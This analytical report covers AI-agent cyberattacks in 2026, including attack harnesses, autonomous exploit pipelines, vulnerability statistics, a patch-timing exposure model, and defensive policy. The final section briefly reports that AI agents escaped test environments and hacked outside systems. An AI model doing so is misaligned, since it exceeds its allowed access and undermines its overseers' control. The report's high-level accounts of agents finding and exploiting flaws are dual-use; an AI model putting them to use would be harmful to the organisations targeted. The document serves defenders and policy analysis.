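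The FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI calls the technology "super intelligence" because a Trump administration order requires it, so the term is not an assessment of the tools' capability. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" such attacks, but that the FBI named no victims or culprits.

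The largest single claim comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which says a group it calls Vapor Panda compromised 140 targets in 11 days and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries (Kapko, 2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*). If the two numbers count the same things, up to 70% of the attempts succeeded. A year earlier, GTG-1002 had compromised only a handful of about 30 targets. Better tools may explain part of the difference, but Vapor Panda may also have picked easier targets, and CrowdStrike may count more limited access as a compromise.

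Government agencies in two countries, along with several companies, agree that attacks rose, so the increase itself is hard to doubt. Its size is much less certain, because investigators can only count the attacks they notice, and the agents of autumn 2026 were easy to notice.

### Ready-made attack harnesses

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems with permission and report how they did it. Programmers have built agents for this work, and some are free to download. ARTEX, which the NCSC considers the most prominent, appeared in July 2026, and attackers were abusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). Attackers reportedly used it in October to compromise the European Commission.

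GTG-1002's operators built their own harness, but a tool like this saves attackers that work. That may explain the timing of the rise, since models had already been able to do most stages of an intrusion for at least a year. But models also improved and became cheaper over the summer, so the tools are probably not the only cause.

Google's reports show the same shift from generating content to acting. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers' "industrial-scale" use of generative models. The November edition, subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous groups of agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the users of such tools include criminals after money and suspected Chinese espionage groups. The agents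 can exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics when a target responds.

Google also reported the first case it had seen in which attackers found and exploited vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop". The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. Their system took newly released patches for popular web applications, worked out which flaws the patches fixed, wrote exploits and ran them. It was labelled a pilot in its settings. The server also held data stolen from victims, but that alone doesn't prove that the automated exploits obtained it. The quoted phrase applies only to the steps between a patch and an attack. People had built the system, and its activity suggested that they were interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

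Most of the tools also left traces that defenders could find because, in Google's words, they "trade stealth for velocity". This helps defenders for now, although both Google and the NCSC expect that later versions may hide better. Speed is already a problem, because an alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an attack earlier in 2026 in which agents took over a cloud resource, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours.

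### Dream's account of an attack on Taiwan

In August, Dream, an Israeli security company, made the most dramatic claim about autonomy. ClawBeat's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense* (2026), a summary of a TechRadar article, reports that, according to Dream, eight agents working in parallel attacked Asian government bodies in 12 waves over four days and compromised 85 accounts. The system used two publicly available agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, and adapted without any change to the model itself. It rated its confidence in each discovery to choose its next step, and when an approach failed, it searched published security research for another.

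Dream's case appears to be the one that Tom's Hardware, citing an Israeli firm, reported as the "first-ever end-to-end autonomous cyberattack". TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* seems to cover the same case. Both headlines name Taiwan as the target.

Abdullahi (2026), in *Taiwan Reports AI-Agent Cyberattacks on Government Networks*, reports that Taiwan said AI agents had helped to target government systems. This official statement supports the basic story, but "helped" is much weaker than "end-to-end", and the statement doesn't establish the number of accounts, who was behind the attack, or how small a part people played. Google's claim in November to have seen something for the first time is another reason for caution. Google may have meant only the discovery and exploitation of flaws, which would leave room for an earlier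 attack by other methods, or it may not have accepted Dream's description.

Dream sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise how advanced they are. It seems safe to conclude that agents took part in an attack on Taiwan's government, and to treat the rest of the company's account as a plausible claim by a vendor.

### Twice as many flaws, twice as many exploited

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

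The share of flaws that were exploited held steady at 1.4%, but the total number of flaws rose from below 50,000 in 2025 to 100,000 in 2026. That meant 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. Defenders therefore had about twice as many flaws worth treating as emergencies, with six weeks of 2026 left.

The steady share also suggests that the additional flaws were not mostly trivial. If there had been 50,000 flaws in 2025 and attackers had ignored all 50,000 additional ones, the exploited share would have fallen to 0.7%. Instead, they seem to have exploited about the same proportion of the additional flaws as of the earlier ones.

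Google's data support the same conclusion. Markovic reports that both disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. In August, attackers used 22 zero-days (flaws exploited before a patch exists), compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. One month could be an outlier, but the zero-day count is the most important figure to track because installing every patch immediately does not protect an organisation against these flaws.

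These counts measure flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw used once counts as much as one used against 10,000 companies. The true share for 2026 may be higher, because attackers have had little time to exploit the most recent flaws and some exploitation goes unnoticed. But many of these flaws had been in the software for years before AI found them, and patching them leaves fewer for attackers to find later.

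### Time to exploit against time to patch

The contest over a known flaw is largely a race. Suppose that a patch comes out on day 0, that attackers have a working exploit E days later, and that an organisation installs the patch on its N machines at a steady rate over T days. If T is longer than E, some machines are still unpatched when the exploit arrives. Their total exposure, in machine-days, is

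exposure = N × (T − E)² / (2T)

When the exploit arrives, N × (T − E)/T machines are still vulnerable. That number falls steadily to zero over the remaining T − E days, so on average half of those machines are vulnerable during that time.

A company with 1,000 machines might need 30 days to patch them all. If attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, a third of the machines are still vulnerable when it is ready, and the exposure is 1,667 machine-days. If agents cut the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to about 14,000 machine-days. The table gives results for other patching times.

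| Time to patch all machines | Exploit after 20 days | Exploit after 1 day | Exploit after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1,667 | 14,017 | 14,958 |
| 10 days | 0 | 4,050 | 4,958 |
| 3 days | 0 | 667 | 1,459 |

With agents writing exploits in a day, this company would have to finish patching in about five days to be as safe as before. If the number of exploited flaws also doubles, its exposure over a year rises about 17-fold unless it patches faster.

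Attackers gain little from going even faster against a slow organisation (top row). Cutting the exploit time from a day to an hour adds only 7% to the exposure, because the organisation leaves most of its machines unpatched for weeks. For an organisation that patches in three days, the same change more than doubles the exposure. So the slowest organisations already suffer most of the exposure that faster exploits can cause, and they also have the most to gain by patching faster.

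For a zero-day that attackers can exploit X days before the patch comes out, the exposure is N × (X + T/2). If they have a two-week head start, cutting the patching time from 30 days to three lowers the exposure from 29,000 machine-days to 15,500, a reduction of less than half. The same improvement removes 95% of the exposure when the exploit arrives one day after the patch.

Having fewer machines that an attacker can reach helps against zero-days. If only 100 of the 1,000 machines are accessible from the internet, the exposure at the edge of the network falls by 90%, whatever X and T are. This is one reason to like the NCSC's advice of December 1, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

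The model leaves out a lot. An exposed machine is not necessarily breached, patches sometimes break things, and many intrusions start with a stolen password, which a patch can't fix.

### What attackers gain

An attacker needs only one opening. Suppose a company has 200 systems that outsiders can reach, and each has a 1% chance of containing a weakness that is easy to find. The chance that none does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so an attacker who checks them all has about an 87% chance of finding a way in. A person might have checked the ten most promising and moved on to another company. An agent can check all 200 with little effort, which is why the NCSC warns that attackers may now take minutes to find a forgotten key that would once have gone unnoticed for years.

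Attackers also don't need anyone's permission. In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, and this imbalance was central to his argument. Martin reports that Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that all offensive problems are technical problems. Defenders have technical problems too, but they must also get a budget, persuade a department to accept an hour of downtime and avoid breaking anything. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker can try another company, but a hospital whose defensive agent does the same may have to cancel operations.

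No usage policy binds attackers either, whereas safety filters blocked part of Hugging Face's own investigation in July. Attackers also benefit directly from slow patching, as the table shows.

None of this requires new goals or methods. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing what hostile groups want.

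### What defenders gain

Defenders can search their own code for flaws before anyone else does. A company that repairs a flaw before releasing a product doesn't have to race attackers to patch it later. Attackers can search open-source code in the same way, but usually not a company's private code.

Defenders also see more of their systems, and once an attacker is inside, the odds shift toward the defender, who needs to notice only one step. Suppose an intruder needs five more steps to reach anything valuable, and the defender has a 30% chance of noticing each one. The intruder gets through all five unnoticed only 17% of the time. This assumes the chances are independent, which is optimistic, since a company with poor logs may miss all five steps for the same reason. Fast attacks also leave the defender less time to act on a warning.

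The best evidence for the defenders' side is the NCSC's statement that security best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. This can make the problem sound easier than it is, because the same practices were available before September 2026 and many organisations had not adopted them. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed.

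In the longer run, agents might do much of this work. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches at machine speed. Chismon doesn't think such systems are mature enough to rely on yet. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* likewise describes the benefits for attackers as near-term and those for defenders as further off.

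### How fast institutions adapt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan offer a third view of AI's effects in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

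Applied to security, this view makes T more important than E, and the autumn attacks mostly support it. The weaknesses were familiar and the fixes were known. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations had tolerated. On this account, an organisation that has a list of its internet-facing systems and someone with the authority to update them can fare much better than one that faces the same agents without them.

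In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on December 1, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. Two AI models had just solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, which had no planted flaws. If attackers get models like these, a larger share of attacks may use flaws that no one has patched, and even a well-run organisation would be more exposed than the autumn figures suggest.

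The evidence so far suggests that agents help attackers more than defenders, at least when the target has weak security. Large software companies with their own engineers may come out ahead, because they can use the same models to find flaws in their own code and release patches to everyone. A small town council does not benefit until it installs those patches, and attackers' agents can already find its systems.

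### Attempts to give defenders a head start

Developers have tried to give defenders an advantage by letting them use strong models first. How much that helps depends on how soon attackers get similar models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that attackers have to wait 6-7 months for similar open-weight models, which nobody can take away from them.

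Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. If Epoch's gap applies to that model, open-weight models with similar security ability would have arrived in October or early November. Those six or seven months were long enough for Microsoft to fix thousands of flaws, but far too short for volunteer maintainers of open-source projects to clear a backlog of reports that could last for years. Early access helps defenders most when they can already fix flaws quickly. If the same gap holds, by about July 2027 anyone could download a model with the ability that the AI Security Institute measured in December.

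Refusals by hosted models may force a determined attacker to switch to an open-weight model that is half a year behind. That gap matters for the hardest attacks, such as those that need an undiscovered flaw in a well-tested product. It matters much less for the attacks that increased in autumn 2026, because even a cheap model can try a stolen password or look for an unpatched server. The refusals were also unreliable. The automated exploit system that Google found was connected to several leading hosted models as well as to local ones.

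Programmes for vetted users try to avoid hindering defenders by checking who a customer is. But because access is resold illegally, the person using an account may not be the person who passed the check. Small organisations may never apply, so the programmes would help them more if their security suppliers and software vendors took part.

Removing free software from one site hardly slows its spread once people have copies. ThreatRoundup reports that GitHub no longer hosted ARTEX after October 8, but a count of its control panels visible on the internet reached 8,427 by November 24. About 90% of them had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total isn't a count of attackers.

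These measures seem worth keeping, mostly because they give defenders more time against the most capable attackers. They can't be the main defence against attacks that need neither a leading model nor a new flaw.

### Guidance on agents and the Commission's inquiries

Government guidance has focused more on how organisations use agents. In 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, the United States and New Zealand published joint guidance, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises. The guidance warns about agents with too much access to outside systems, data and tools, about behaviour that is hard to predict or explain, and about problems that are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions.

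The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends that an internal AI tool that reads outside material, such as emails or invoices, be unable to make payments, modify records or change settings unless a person confirms the action. This is sound advice because it doesn't depend on the model detecting misleading text.

The FBI also wants organisations to contain attacks automatically, by revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected machines before a person reviews the case. This can be compatible with the joint guidance, which treats actions too fast for review as a danger, if organisations automate narrow actions that they can quickly reverse. For example, a fixed rule can cancel a suspicious session without giving an agent the freedom to reconfigure the network. Isolating a machine is riskier, since the models in Barnes's tests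 often acted against the wrong target, and an attacker might trigger the rule deliberately to cut off a critical server. Organisations would benefit from deciding in advance which machines the rule may never isolate.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

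Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether these powers cover tests inside a company. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption excludes such tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If so, the Commission could act against a model on sale but not against an unreleased one, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
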